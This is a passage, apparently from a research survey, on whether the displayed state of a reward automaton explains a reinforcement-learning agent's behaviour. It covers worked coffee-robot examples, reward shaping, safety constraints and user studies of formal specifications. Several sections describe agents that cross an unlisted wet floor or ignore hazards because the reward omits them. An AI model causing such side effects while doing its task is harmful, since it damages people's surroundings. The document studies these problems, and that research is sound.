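The start state is always the same, so the first labels determine u(1) and r(1). The second labels and u(1) then determine u(2) and r(2), and so on to the end. The return, r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + …, and the sequence of sentences on the display therefore depend only on the sequence of labels. The agent's positions and actions affect both only through the labelling function.

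Two episodes with the same labels at the same steps therefore have the same return and the same explanation throughout. Likewise, if two policies produce every sequence of labels with the same probability, they have the same expected return, and an observer who sees only the display cannot tell them apart. Parac and colleagues call reward machines "compact trace representations", and a trace contains only labels.

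Suppose the office is five columns to the right of the coffee and four rows up, with no labelled cells in between. A shortest route takes five moves right and four up in any order, so there are 9! / (5! × 4!) = 126 of them. On every route, the first eight moves have no labels and the ninth has the label "office". The display shows "It has the coffee and is now going to the office" throughout, and the return from the coffee onward is 0.9⁸, about 0.430. After four moves the agent can be on any of five cells, and the outermost two are eight steps apart.

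The reward doesn't explain why the agent went up first, because going right first would have earned just as much. The explanation lies in the training run, for example in which of two nearly equal estimates ended up slightly higher. A display can leave this out without losing any information about the task, but its users then won't know which route the agent tends to take, which matters if someone has left a ladder on one of them.

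Discounting limits how far the agent is likely to stray. With a discount factor of 0.9, a detour of two steps reduces the return by 19%, so a well-trained agent should stay on a shortest route. With 0.99, the value Parac and Ardon used, the same detour reduces it by only 2%. A learning algorithm that gets within a few percent of the best return could leave such a detour in place.

Experiments with ordinary rewards show how different near-optimal policies can be. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) searched for policies that behave as differently as possible while still earning close to the best return, and found distinct patterns of locomotion in simulated bodies. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) looked for varied policies in a grid of nine rooms. Its method found four policies that reached the goal through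 different doors and rooms when set to find four, and five clearly distinct ones when set to find six. With an automaton whose only proposition was "goal", the display would have shown the same sentence whichever of these rooms the agent was passing through.

### The near coffee machine and the far one

Even an observer who knows that the agent is optimal can expect the wrong route. Suppose a robot works in a building with two coffee machines. The near one is two steps from the robot, at a dead end, and ten steps from the office. The far one is five steps from the robot and four from the office. The only reward is 1 on the last step, and the discount factor is 0.9. (The building has corridors instead of grid cells, because on a grid two routes between the same cells always differ by an even number of steps.)

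| Coffee machine | Steps to the coffee | Steps from there to the office | Whole task | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 |
| far | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 |

The optimal policy sends the robot to the far coffee machine. The display reads "It has no coffee and is going to get some", which is true. But an observer who sees a coffee machine two steps away will probably expect the robot to go there, and then see it leave in the other direction. Unlike in the coffee-and-mail task, the automaton state identifies a single subgoal here. The difficulty is that the same event can happen in two places.

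Write k(x) for the number of steps to machine x, and V(x, u₁) for the best return from there once the robot has its coffee. Going to machine x gives a return of

γ^k(x) × V(x, u₁),

which is 0.9² × 0.387 for the near machine and 0.9⁵ × 0.729 for the far one. The subgoal of getting coffee explains the first factor, which favors short trips. The second factor comes from the rest of the task. The subgoal is enough to explain the robot's choice only if V is the same wherever the event can happen, or if there is only one such place.

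An agent trained with HRM ignores the second factor when it chooses its moves, because each option learns only to reach its own event quickly. With the bonus of 1 from Toro Icarte and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the coffee option's value is 0.9 for the near machine and 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, for the far one, so the robot goes to the near one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such options "myopic" and give the same example in the office grid, where the option goes to the closest coffee cell even though this makes the whole task longer. The high-level policy cannot correct the mistake, because it can choose to get coffee but not which coffee.

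An HRM robot and a CRM robot could thus start from the same spot and walk in opposite directions, even though the same sentence is used to explain both. The observer's guess would be right for the HRM robot, which has the worse policy.

Other methods with separate subgoals have similar limits. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, the low-level policy receives a reward of 1 when it completes the chosen subtask and 0 otherwise, so its reward also does not favor the far machine. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) acknowledge that their value estimates do not fully capture what the task requires after the current subgoals.

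The same difference appears in how the cheetah robot moves. CRM agents learned to slow down before reaching A or B so that they could turn around quickly. HRM agents ran at full speed until the event, needed several more steps to stop, and completed about six laps, compared with nine for CRM agents. A display would read "It is going to B" for both. That explains why the robot is running, but not that the CRM agent brakes because it has to return to A after B. A better display for this task would read "It is going to B and then back to A." The display can include the return to A because the machine fixes the order, but the reader still has to work out why returning to A makes the agent brake.

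### A wet floor outside the vocabulary

Now suppose the robot has fetched its coffee from the far machine, and a cleaner has just mopped part of the four-step route to the office. The robot will leave tracks if it takes this route. Another route is dry but takes five steps. The automaton has no proposition for wet floors, so neither route has any labels before the office.

| Route to the office | Whole task | Return | Display on the way |
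|---|---|---|---|
| across the wet floor | 9 steps | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 | "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." |
| around it | 10 steps | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 | "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." |

The optimal policy crosses the wet floor. On the display, the only difference is that "It has delivered the coffee" appears one step earlier than it would on the dry route, which looks like good performance. If the dry route also took four steps, the two displays would match exactly, and the reward would give the robot no reason to prefer one route over the other.

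Discounting discourages pointless detours, but it discourages the detour around the wet floor just as much. For any discount factor γ below 1, the dry route earns γ times as much as the wet one. Without discounting, the two routes earn the same, so the robot still has no reason to keep off the wet floor.

Researchers knew about this kind of problem before reward machines existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observed that a reward for a task often leaves out common-sense constraints on how to do it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considered cases where a designer writes a reward with certain training scenarios in mind and the agent then encounters something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. The paper proposed that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and plan cautiously in situations that evidence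 doesn't cover.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) point out that an incomplete objective leaves the agent discretion over how to achieve it. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it, while other agents wait. An automaton that records only the agent's progress on its own product would be in the same state whether or not the agent had returned the tool.

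A reward automaton makes such omissions easier to find in advance. Its propositions form a short, explicit list, so a reader can see that wet floors are missing. An observer who sees only the current state doesn't get this information.

### Adding the missing proposition

The designer can add a proposition, "wet", that is true when the robot stands on a wet part of the floor. This doesn't require a new state, because the machine can stay in u₁ and give a reward of −c when the robot steps on the wet floor. If only the seventh step of the task is wet, crossing the floor earns 0.9⁸ − 0.9⁶c. This is less than the 0.9⁹ for the dry route if c is greater than 0.081, so a penalty of 0.1 is enough. If the dry route were ten steps longer than the wet one instead of one, the penalty would have to be about 0.53. To set the penalty, the designer therefore has to decide how many extra steps the robot should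 take to keep the floor clean.

With the penalty in place, the robot goes around the wet floor, but the display still reads "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." The detour comes from a rule that leads from u₁ back to u₁, so the current state doesn't reveal the reason for it. The designer can add a fixed reminder to the sentence, such as "It avoids wet floors where it can." This explains the detour if there is a wet floor nearby and the policy has learned to respond to it, but the reminder will also appear when the robot turns for some other reason.

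If later rewards depend on earlier conduct, the automaton needs more states. For example, the designer might want the robot to dry its wheels after crossing a wet floor, close any door it has opened, and return any key it has borrowed. As with packages to collect, keeping track of each requirement can double the number of states, so the coffee task's two non-terminal states could become 2 × 2³ = 16. The display could then show "It has the coffee, its wheels are wet, and it has left a door open", and the observer would learn much more about the robot's conduct.

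This growth also affects training. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) combines a reward machine with two automata that forbid certain actions and environment states. Its method learns a separate value function for each combination of the three machines' states, so a five-state reward machine with automata of three and four states requires 60 value functions.

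The increase is steeper for algorithms that learn the machine from experience. *FORM* (2025) gives a formula for the number of candidate rules for transition conditions. This number grows with the square of the number of states and in proportion to the number of propositions. If each pair of states is allowed one condition, the formula gives 36 candidate rules for four states and three propositions, and 504 for eight states and six propositions. The paper concludes that learning soon becomes infeasible, and proposes writing the conditions in first-order logic, which can refer to groups of objects. Krug and Neider note that machines with first-order conditions often need fewer states.

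Someone must also anticipate hazards such as wet floors before the robot encounters them. Parac and Ardon instruct their language model to include only propositions that are "necessary for representing the tasks". For repeating tasks, they also tell it not to add failure states unless the task description names something to avoid. These instructions keep the machine small and the number of detectors low, but they rule out precautions the user has not mentioned.

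When the user mentions something to avoid, the machine can include it. In one of Parac and Ardon's tasks, the agent had to visit a red object, a blue one and a green one while avoiding triangles, and it succeeded in 95% of episodes. On a similar task in a 3D room, where the agent had to collect three balls without ever picking up a box, it succeeded in 56%, and perfect labels raised this only to 58%. They measured success at the stated tasks, so the results don't show what else the agents did on the way.

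Propositions can also describe behavior over time. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), the labelling function takes the episode's history as input instead of a single transition. A proposition can therefore be a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on measured quantities over time. For example, a proposition could be "the robot has stayed below walking speed for the last ten seconds", and the automaton could change state when it became false. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a reward machine to express detailed driving rules. Krug and Neider describe an earlier design by Zhou and Li in which the transitions and rewards can depend on the whole trajectory so far. They consider it less user-friendly because the user has to provide input for each new environment and task.

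An agent could also learn the rule from incidents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes an agent that receives only a yes-or-no danger signal and turns its experience into written rules. In a test environment for side effects, one round of experience produced the rule that entering certain cells from the north is dangerous while entering them from the west is safe, along with the advice that "a longer safe route is always preferred". A sentence like this could explain why a robot goes around a wet floor, which the automaton state cannot. But something still has to send the danger signal when the robot leaves tracks.

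### Rewarding conduct without an event

In the general form of the reward machine, each automaton state outputs a reward function over (s, a, s′). Two runs with the same labels still produce the same display, because the labels alone determine the next automaton state, but their returns can differ. For example, the machine for the cheetah robot gives a reward of 1,000 for each lap and deducts a small penalty at every step that grows with the square of the forces on the joints. If two agents reach A and B at the same steps, their displays are identical, but the one that moves with less force earns more.

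A designer could handle the wet floor the same way, by making the reward function of u₁ deduct something whenever the robot is on it. This requires no new proposition or automaton state, but the state's name then describes less of what the agent is rewarded for. A state named "has the coffee" could have a reward function that penalizes wet floors, noise and sudden turns, and an observer would have to read the function's code to find out.

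Some of the reward can also come from outside the machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues add the machine's reward to any reward the environment already gives. Voloshin (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, separates the two roles more strictly, using a temporal-logic formula to specify what the agent must do and a cost function only to choose among the policies that satisfy it. If each wet step had a cost, the robot would take the dry route however long it was, provided it still delivered the coffee. We could then explain the robot's trip to the office by the formula and its choice of route by the cost.

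Designers usually deal with side effects by adjusting the reward by hand each time they notice one, according to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). That paper instead proposes an automatic extra reward based on how well the agent could still carry out other tasks in the same environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a product but hard to penalize every way it could do damage. In that paper, having the agent preserve its ability to earn a single, randomly generated reward was enough to prevent many side effects.

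Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues account for the agent's effect on others. In the simplest version of their method, the agent receives an extra reward at the end of its task, equal to the return that others can expect from then on, multiplied by γ and by a "caring coefficient". Suppose this coefficient is 1, and the cleaner can expect a return of 1 if the floor is still clean and 0.7 if it needs mopping again. Crossing the wet floor earns 0.9⁸ × (1 + 0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.702, and going around it earns 0.9⁹ × (1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.736, so the robot goes around. If tracks lowered the cleaner's return only to 0.8, crossing would earn slightly more than going around, and the robot would cross.

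These three methods work with ordinary reward functions, but a designer could add any of them to the output of a reward machine. The robot would then go around the floor for the cleaner's sake, or to preserve its ability to do other tasks. Someone who saw only the automaton state would attribute the whole trip to the coffee.

### Shaping by automaton state

Many systems give extra rewards for progress through the automaton, a technique called *reward shaping*. It might seem that these rewards tie the agent's moves more closely to the displayed subgoal. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, software first calculates a value v(u) for each automaton state, as if every transition took one step. In the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, v(u₀) is 0.9, v(u₁) is 1, and the terminal states have a value of 0. Each time the automaton reads labels and goes from u to u′, which may be the same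 state, the agent receives an extra reward of v(u) − γv(u′):

| What happens | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| a step in u₀ without an event | 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| the agent picks up the coffee | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| a step in u₁ without an event | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |
| the agent delivers the coffee | 1 − 0 = 1 |

All steps without an event in the same automaton state earn the same extra reward, whether the agent moves toward the office, away from it or across a wet floor. The extra rewards also add up to the same total for every completed episode. Their discounted sum is

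[v(u₀) − γv(u(1))] + γ[v(u(1)) − γv(u(2))] + …,

in which each value cancels with the next until only v(u₀) = 0.9 remains. Shaping therefore raises the return of the wet route from 0.430 to 1.330 and that of the dry route from 0.387 to 1.287, and the difference is still 0.043. The near coffee machine remains the worse choice, with a return of 1.214 instead of 0.314.

Designers use shaping to speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. In the experiments, shaping helped CRM on the gridworlds but not on the tasks with continuous states. A partly trained agent may well behave differently with shaping than without it. But once an agent has learned an optimal policy, shaping by automaton state adds no reason for any of its moves.

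Parac and Ardon also reward progress within an interval. A vision-language model estimates from an image how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and software combines these estimates into a bonus. The bonus has the same mathematical form as the one above, so it is also meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. It sometimes sped up early learning, but it had little effect on final performance.

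A display could show this estimate as a progress bar, which would change between events but could mislead an observer. On the way to the far coffee machine, the robot's distance from the nearest coffee first rises from two steps to three, so a bar based on this distance would fall even though the robot was taking the best route. Parac and Ardon report a different fault. When an event requires two propositions at once, they take the lower of the two progress estimates, which can be too high. For example, an agent that has to reach a red circle may be close to a red triangle and a blue circle while the red circle is far away.

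### Limits on conduct within a state

Some methods restrict what the agent may do in each automaton state. Manganaris and colleagues derive these restrictions from the automaton. In each state, they forbid events after which the task can no longer succeed. Guo and colleagues call such events avoid subgoals.

For each action, the agent then learns to estimate the expected return and the lowest level of safety that will occur from that point on, which is negative for a violation. The policy takes the action with the highest expected return among those whose safety estimate is above zero. These estimates can explain some detours. If the action with the highest expected return has a negative safety estimate, a display could read "It is going to the goal, and the direct way is unsafe."

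Manganaris and colleagues tested this with a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The hazards were regions that existed only in the task specification, so nothing physical kept the agents out. One task had a hazard that mattered only until the agent reached its first goal, so the restriction depended on the automaton state. The table shows the range of average success rates across the tasks:

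| Method | Six tests without hazards | Nine tests with hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Manganaris and colleagues' method | 84–100% | 60–100% |
| logical options | 76–100% | 0–15% |
| CRM with reward shaping | 0–61% | 0–4% |

The low figures for CRM are weak evidence about safety, because it also failed most of the tests without hazards. The result for logical options, the method Araki and colleagues introduced, is more informative. These agents reliably reached their goals when there was nothing to avoid but mostly failed when there was, even though training penalized them 1,000 for every step in a hazardous region. The explanation "It is going to the goal and avoiding the hazard" would correctly describe such an agent's task but would often be false of its behavior.

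Manganaris and colleagues prove that, for a finite environment and under assumptions about the learning rates, their method converges to a policy that never violates the restrictions if such a policy exists. *RECREG* (2026) points out that this gives no explicit guarantee while the agent is still learning. *RECREG* is a form of shielding, in which a separate mechanism enforces the restrictions, and it also enforces them with high probability during learning. When such a mechanism overrides the policy, an explanation of the resulting move has to include the override, as with the corrected movements of the hot-dog robots.

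All of these restrictions depend on propositions in the specification. A designer can add others without rewriting the task by running a second automaton alongside the first. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses one automaton per constraint and assigns a cost to each of its states. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) lets a separate authority write the restrictions in terms of its own features of the world, even if the agent doesn't use those features. For example, a building manager could ban all robots from wet floors, whatever their errands. The agent learns to comply as far as possible while still pursuing its task.

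A display could show the states of both automata, for example "It has the coffee and is now going to the office. Wet floors are off limits." An observer who saw the robot leave the direct route would then have a likely reason for the detour. The explanation would cover only the hazards that the designer or the manager had listed, and it would be correct only if the policy responded to them.

### Missing measurements

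No published experiment appears to have measured what agents trained with reward automata do to things outside the automaton's vocabulary. Manganaris and colleagues counted violations of hazards the specification named. The research on side effects and on varied behavior used ordinary rewards. We therefore don't know how often a correct state explanation accompanies behavior the observer would object to, or how much trained agents' behavior varies within one automaton state.

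The office grid would be enough for a first test. Researchers could add wet cells that no proposition marks, placed so that crossing them saves two steps, and train many copies of an agent with each of the four methods. They could then count how often the copies cross the wet cells and compare the routes of copies whose displays are identical. An optimal agent would cross whenever that shortened the whole task. Researchers can't calculate from the machine how often imperfectly trained networks would cross, or how many of the 126 equally short routes a set of retrained copies would use.

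## Whether people draw the right conclusions from automata

A state explanation can meet the first four conditions and still mislead its reader. No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret the displayed state of a reward automaton, so the evidence has to come from studies of similar material, such as temporal-logic formulas, descriptions of what an agent can do, and explanations by agents that store their goals explicitly.

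### The case for readability

*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives four reasons why people find automata easy to understand. A person can draw an automaton as a graph, check each step of its computation by hand, and follow its arrows to produce examples of the sequences it describes. Engineers have also used automata to design systems for decades, so many readers already know how they work.

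The coffee machine has all these advantages. A reader with a drawing of it can start at u₀, follow the labels "none, coffee, none, office" and arrive at "delivered", which nobody could do with the weights of a neural network.

In one of Hammerschmidt and colleagues' examples, researchers inferred an automaton from a printer's control software. A drawing of it showed deadlocks that were hard to see in the raw data and helped find bugs the developers didn't know about. That automaton modeled the software the developers wanted to understand, whereas a reward automaton describes only the task. A drawing of a reward automaton can therefore reveal a state from which the agent can never finish, but not a policy's habit of turning toward the mail room. Someone who checks the automaton by hand can likewise confirm how the labels lead to a state, but not how that state leads to a move.

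Hammerschmidt and colleagues write that interpretation depends on what the user needs and is not inherent in the model. They did not test any readers, but software engineers have done so for related notations. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, tested how six design choices affect readability in aerospace applications, including how a notation shows the overall structure of the state machine. *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (2015) compared timed automata with sequence diagrams and found no significant difference in how well 22 students understood them, though a sample that small could reveal only a large difference.

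### Judging what a specification allows

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports the most direct test of the claim that formal specifications are readable. Sixty-two adults checked specifications written in signal temporal logic. Each question showed a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. The blue team could follow any plan that satisfied the specification. To win, it had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red players.

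Participants chose among three answers: every allowed plan wins (the specification is "valid"), no plan can satisfy the specification, or some allowed plan loses. Each person answered 30 questions and earned more for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would have averaged 33%, but always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

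Most of the mistakes came from accepting specifications that allowed a losing plan. Participants judged these incorrectly significantly more often than correctly, though they were right about valid specifications significantly more often than wrong. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking the coffee task could make the same mistake by picturing the dry route to the office, seeing that it satisfies the automaton, and not noticing that the route across the wet floor does too.

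Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither the text nor the trees made them significantly more accurate. Longer or more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, although all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants in this group were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

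Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a temporal-logic formula. That task is closer to following one episode through an automaton by hand. Participants did better, perhaps partly because they had training and only two answers to choose from. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in all but one comparison. The exception involved sequences that did not satisfy the formula, so here too people had more trouble recognizing a failure.

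Siu and colleagues then searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connect temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social-science research to support their approach, and none had tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications. Siu and colleagues also mention the hot-dog paper by Li, Serlin and colleagues as an example of work that presents formal logic as readable.

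### Practice with examples

A year later, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples (*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, 2024). In their game, a single agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

A control group answered without drawing routes. Two other groups first had to draw routes that the specification allowed, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

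| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| drew routes without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| drew routes with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The overall accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants chose from two answers instead of three.

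The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, about 15 remained in each group. With groups this small and a standard deviation of 15 points, the true difference would have to be about 16 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Drawing routes could therefore help by five points, the difference between the group averages, or not at all.

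When a specification was invalid, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but apparently took a few successful examples as evidence that every allowed route was safe. One participant described a better method: imagine that the robot is "suicidal" and see whether the rules would stop it. Still, the affirmation bias was less clear than in the earlier study, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications.

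### Reading one highlighted state

Reading a state display is much easier than either of these tasks, because the reader sees one sentence and does not have to work out what a formula allows. The low scores therefore don't show that people would misunderstand a display such as "It has the coffee."

How accurately people interpret formal specifications seems to depend on the task. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students in a course on formal specification interpreted the symbols of the language Z correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Of these three tasks, interpreting symbols is the most like reading the name of the current automaton state.

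However, observers may want to draw further conclusions. Suppose someone wants to leave a ladder in a corridor and reads that the robot "is now going to the office". That sentence is compatible with every route to the office, so to decide whether the ladder is safe there, the person has to consider all the routes the robot might take, much as Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider every allowed plan. If the person pictures only the most direct route, they could show the same affirmation bias.

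Ordinary words on a display may add to the problem. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists reading specifications that mentioned real-world things tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. "Going to the office" could likewise make readers think of how a considerate person goes to an office, which includes walking around a wet floor. A label such as "u₁" avoids these associations, but most readers wouldn't know what it means. An experiment could test whether a plainer sentence, such as "Coffee picked up; office not yet reached", would reduce this effect.

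### Descriptions of what an agent can do

There is also evidence that descriptions above the level of single moves can help. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method that finds out what an agent can accomplish and describes it in the user's vocabulary. Each description lists when the agent can do something and what changes as a result. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, for example, the player can defeat a monster if it is alive and in the next cell, and afterward the monster is gone and its cell is empty.

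Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people online and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes that control the player, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities, such as picking up the key. Both groups then saw five pairs of pictures and, for each pair, chose the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that would lead from the first picture to the second. Quality checks left 41 and 43 participants in the two groups. Those who read the capability descriptions were significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers.

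They also understood what the descriptions meant. They had to choose a short summary for each capability from eight options. Everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities, and 91% and 84% did for the other two.

Capabilities resemble the events of a reward automaton, since both describe changes such as "has the key" and leave out the steps in between. The experiment therefore supports the view that people can reason well with a vocabulary of events. But part of the advantage probably came from the answer options, because people given keystroke descriptions had to follow a dozen or so moves across the grid, while those given capability descriptions had to check only a few larger steps.

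Participants also answered different questions from the one an observer of a robot would ask. They saw the end state and worked out how the player could reach it. They did not have to predict which of several things the agent would do next, or which way it would walk to the key. A description of what an agent can do would not be enough to make either prediction. For example, a policy that always took a strange detour to the key would have the same capabilities as one that went straight there.

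### Explanations from agents that have goals

If an explanation gives people the wrong idea about a trained policy, either the explanation or the reader may be at fault. It is easier to tell which with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store beliefs and goals explicitly and use them to choose plans. When a BDI agent explains an action by saying it wanted coffee, the program does contain the goal of getting coffee, and that goal led to the action.

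*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates the method with a coffee-fetching agent. The agent can get coffee from the staff kitchen if it has a staff card, from Ann's office if she is there, or from a shop if it has money. Suppose it fetches its own staff card. A full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee, that Ann is not in her office, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer, which Winikoff calls a *contrastive* explanation, has only two parts. The agent's own card was available, and the agent prefers to use that one.

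In an online experiment, participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analyzed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from participants who failed attention checks or answered questions about trust inconsistently.

Participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust.

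When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. One possible reason is that a contrastive explanation can address a different question from the one the reader has. In one situation, it explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which some readers may have wanted to know.

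A state explanation can fail to answer the reader's question in the same way, because a display shows the same sentence whatever the reader wants to know. "It is now going to the office" is a good answer to why the robot is heading for the office instead of the mail room, but it doesn't explain why the robot took the left corridor instead of the right one.

Winikoff measured trust, perceived understanding and belief that the system had acted correctly, but did not ask participants to predict anything. People who trust a system less may have understood it better. The results do show that an explanation can be faithful without its readers seeing a clear benefit.

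### Claims without tests

Untested claims are also common in research on interpretable policies. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) criticize papers that call a policy interpretable simply because it is a decision tree. They also object to measuring interpretability by the number of nodes, because a person working out a single action follows only one path through the tree.

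They acknowledge that user studies are expensive and propose two measurements that need no participants. Both start by rewriting the policy as a program with every operation written out. The time the program takes to choose an action stands in for how hard a person would find it to work out that action. The program's size stands in for how hard the whole policy would be to read.

These measures would be misleading for a reward automaton. The coffee machine would score extremely well on both, but this would show only that a person can easily work out the automaton state, not that they can predict the agent's next move.

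Asking people whether they like an explanation is also a poor substitute for testing what they conclude from it. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two explanations and answered "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, 75% chose an unqualified yes. But an explanation can make sense and still lead to a wrong prediction. For example, someone who reads "It has no coffee and is going to get some" might wrongly expect the robot to use the nearer coffee machine.

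Other work involves people only as teachers. *CEDAR* (2026) presents automata as interfaces that people can verify, and learns some of them from human corrections in Minecraft. One author supplied all the corrections, so the experiments do not show whether other people would read the automata the same way.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers rely too heavily on participants' reports of their own understanding. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the agent's next action, next subgoal or overall goal. Researchers have run user studies on explanations drawn from a policy's behavior, and the same methods would work for reward automata.

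### The missing experiment

Researchers could run the experiment in the office grid. They would teach participants the coffee task, show them recordings of trained agents, pause each recording between events and ask what the agent will do next. One group would see only the map. A second would also see "It has the coffee," and a third would also see "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." Comparing the second and third groups would show how stating the agent's destination, in addition to what it has already done, affects people's predictions.

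At each pause, participants would predict the next few moves and the next event, and rate their confidence. They could also answer a causal question, such as where the agent would go if someone took its coffee away. Researchers can find the correct answer by making that change in the simulator and running the policy.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar question in a simulated search-and-rescue task, asking participants for the agent's next move "according to the explanation". This wording measures what people think the explanation implies. The coffee experiment would also need to ask what the robot will actually do, because a person who expects it to take the shortest route may have understood the explanation and still be wrong about its route.

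Gyevnar and Towers warn that the next action can be easy to guess. An agent halfway down a corridor will usually keep walking, so researchers should pause the recording where routes divide. They should also avoid moments when the policy is almost equally likely to make either of two moves, since no explanation could help a participant predict which one it will make. Predictions of the next event are easier to score than predictions of the agent's subgoal. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal, but in the coffee task the automaton records which event came next.

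The agents should include some that behave oddly between events:

| Agent | Behavior between events | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| takes the shortest route | walks straight to the office | none |
| makes a detour | passes the mail room on its way to the office | expecting it to go straight there |
| crosses the wet floor | saves two steps and leaves tracks | expecting it to go around |
| ignores the automaton state | walks to the office with or without coffee | expecting it to go back for coffee if it loses its cup |

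The display would show the same sentence for all four agents from the time they picked up the coffee until they reached the office, and that sentence could make people more confident that the agent will take the direct route. If the group that saw the full sentence did worse on the odd agents than the group that saw only the map, the display would do harm in the cases where an observer most needs an explanation.

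Researchers should report the results for ordinary and odd agents separately, because average accuracy depends on the proportion of each in the study. Suppose the full sentence raises accuracy from 60% to 80% for ordinary agents but lowers it from 50% to 20% for odd ones. Average accuracy then rises from 59% to 74% if one agent in ten is odd, but falls from 55% to 50% if half are. Nobody has measured how common odd behavior is among agents trained with reward automata, so researchers cannot yet choose a realistic mix.

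Confidence ratings would show whether people notice when the display is of little use. In Siu and colleagues' study, participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If the same happened here, observers would rely on the display as much for the agent that crosses the wet floor as for the one that walks straight to the office. Offering "I can't tell from this" as an answer would let participants indicate when the sentence isn't enough to answer the question, and it would often be the best answer to questions about the wet floor.

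The experiment would not have to be very large. If scores varied as much as in Siu and colleagues' study, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Researchers should test participants both before and after they watch an agent for several episodes, because people who have seen a robot cross the wet floor three times may predict the fourth crossing correctly whatever the display shows.

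## Explanations drawn from the policy's own behavior

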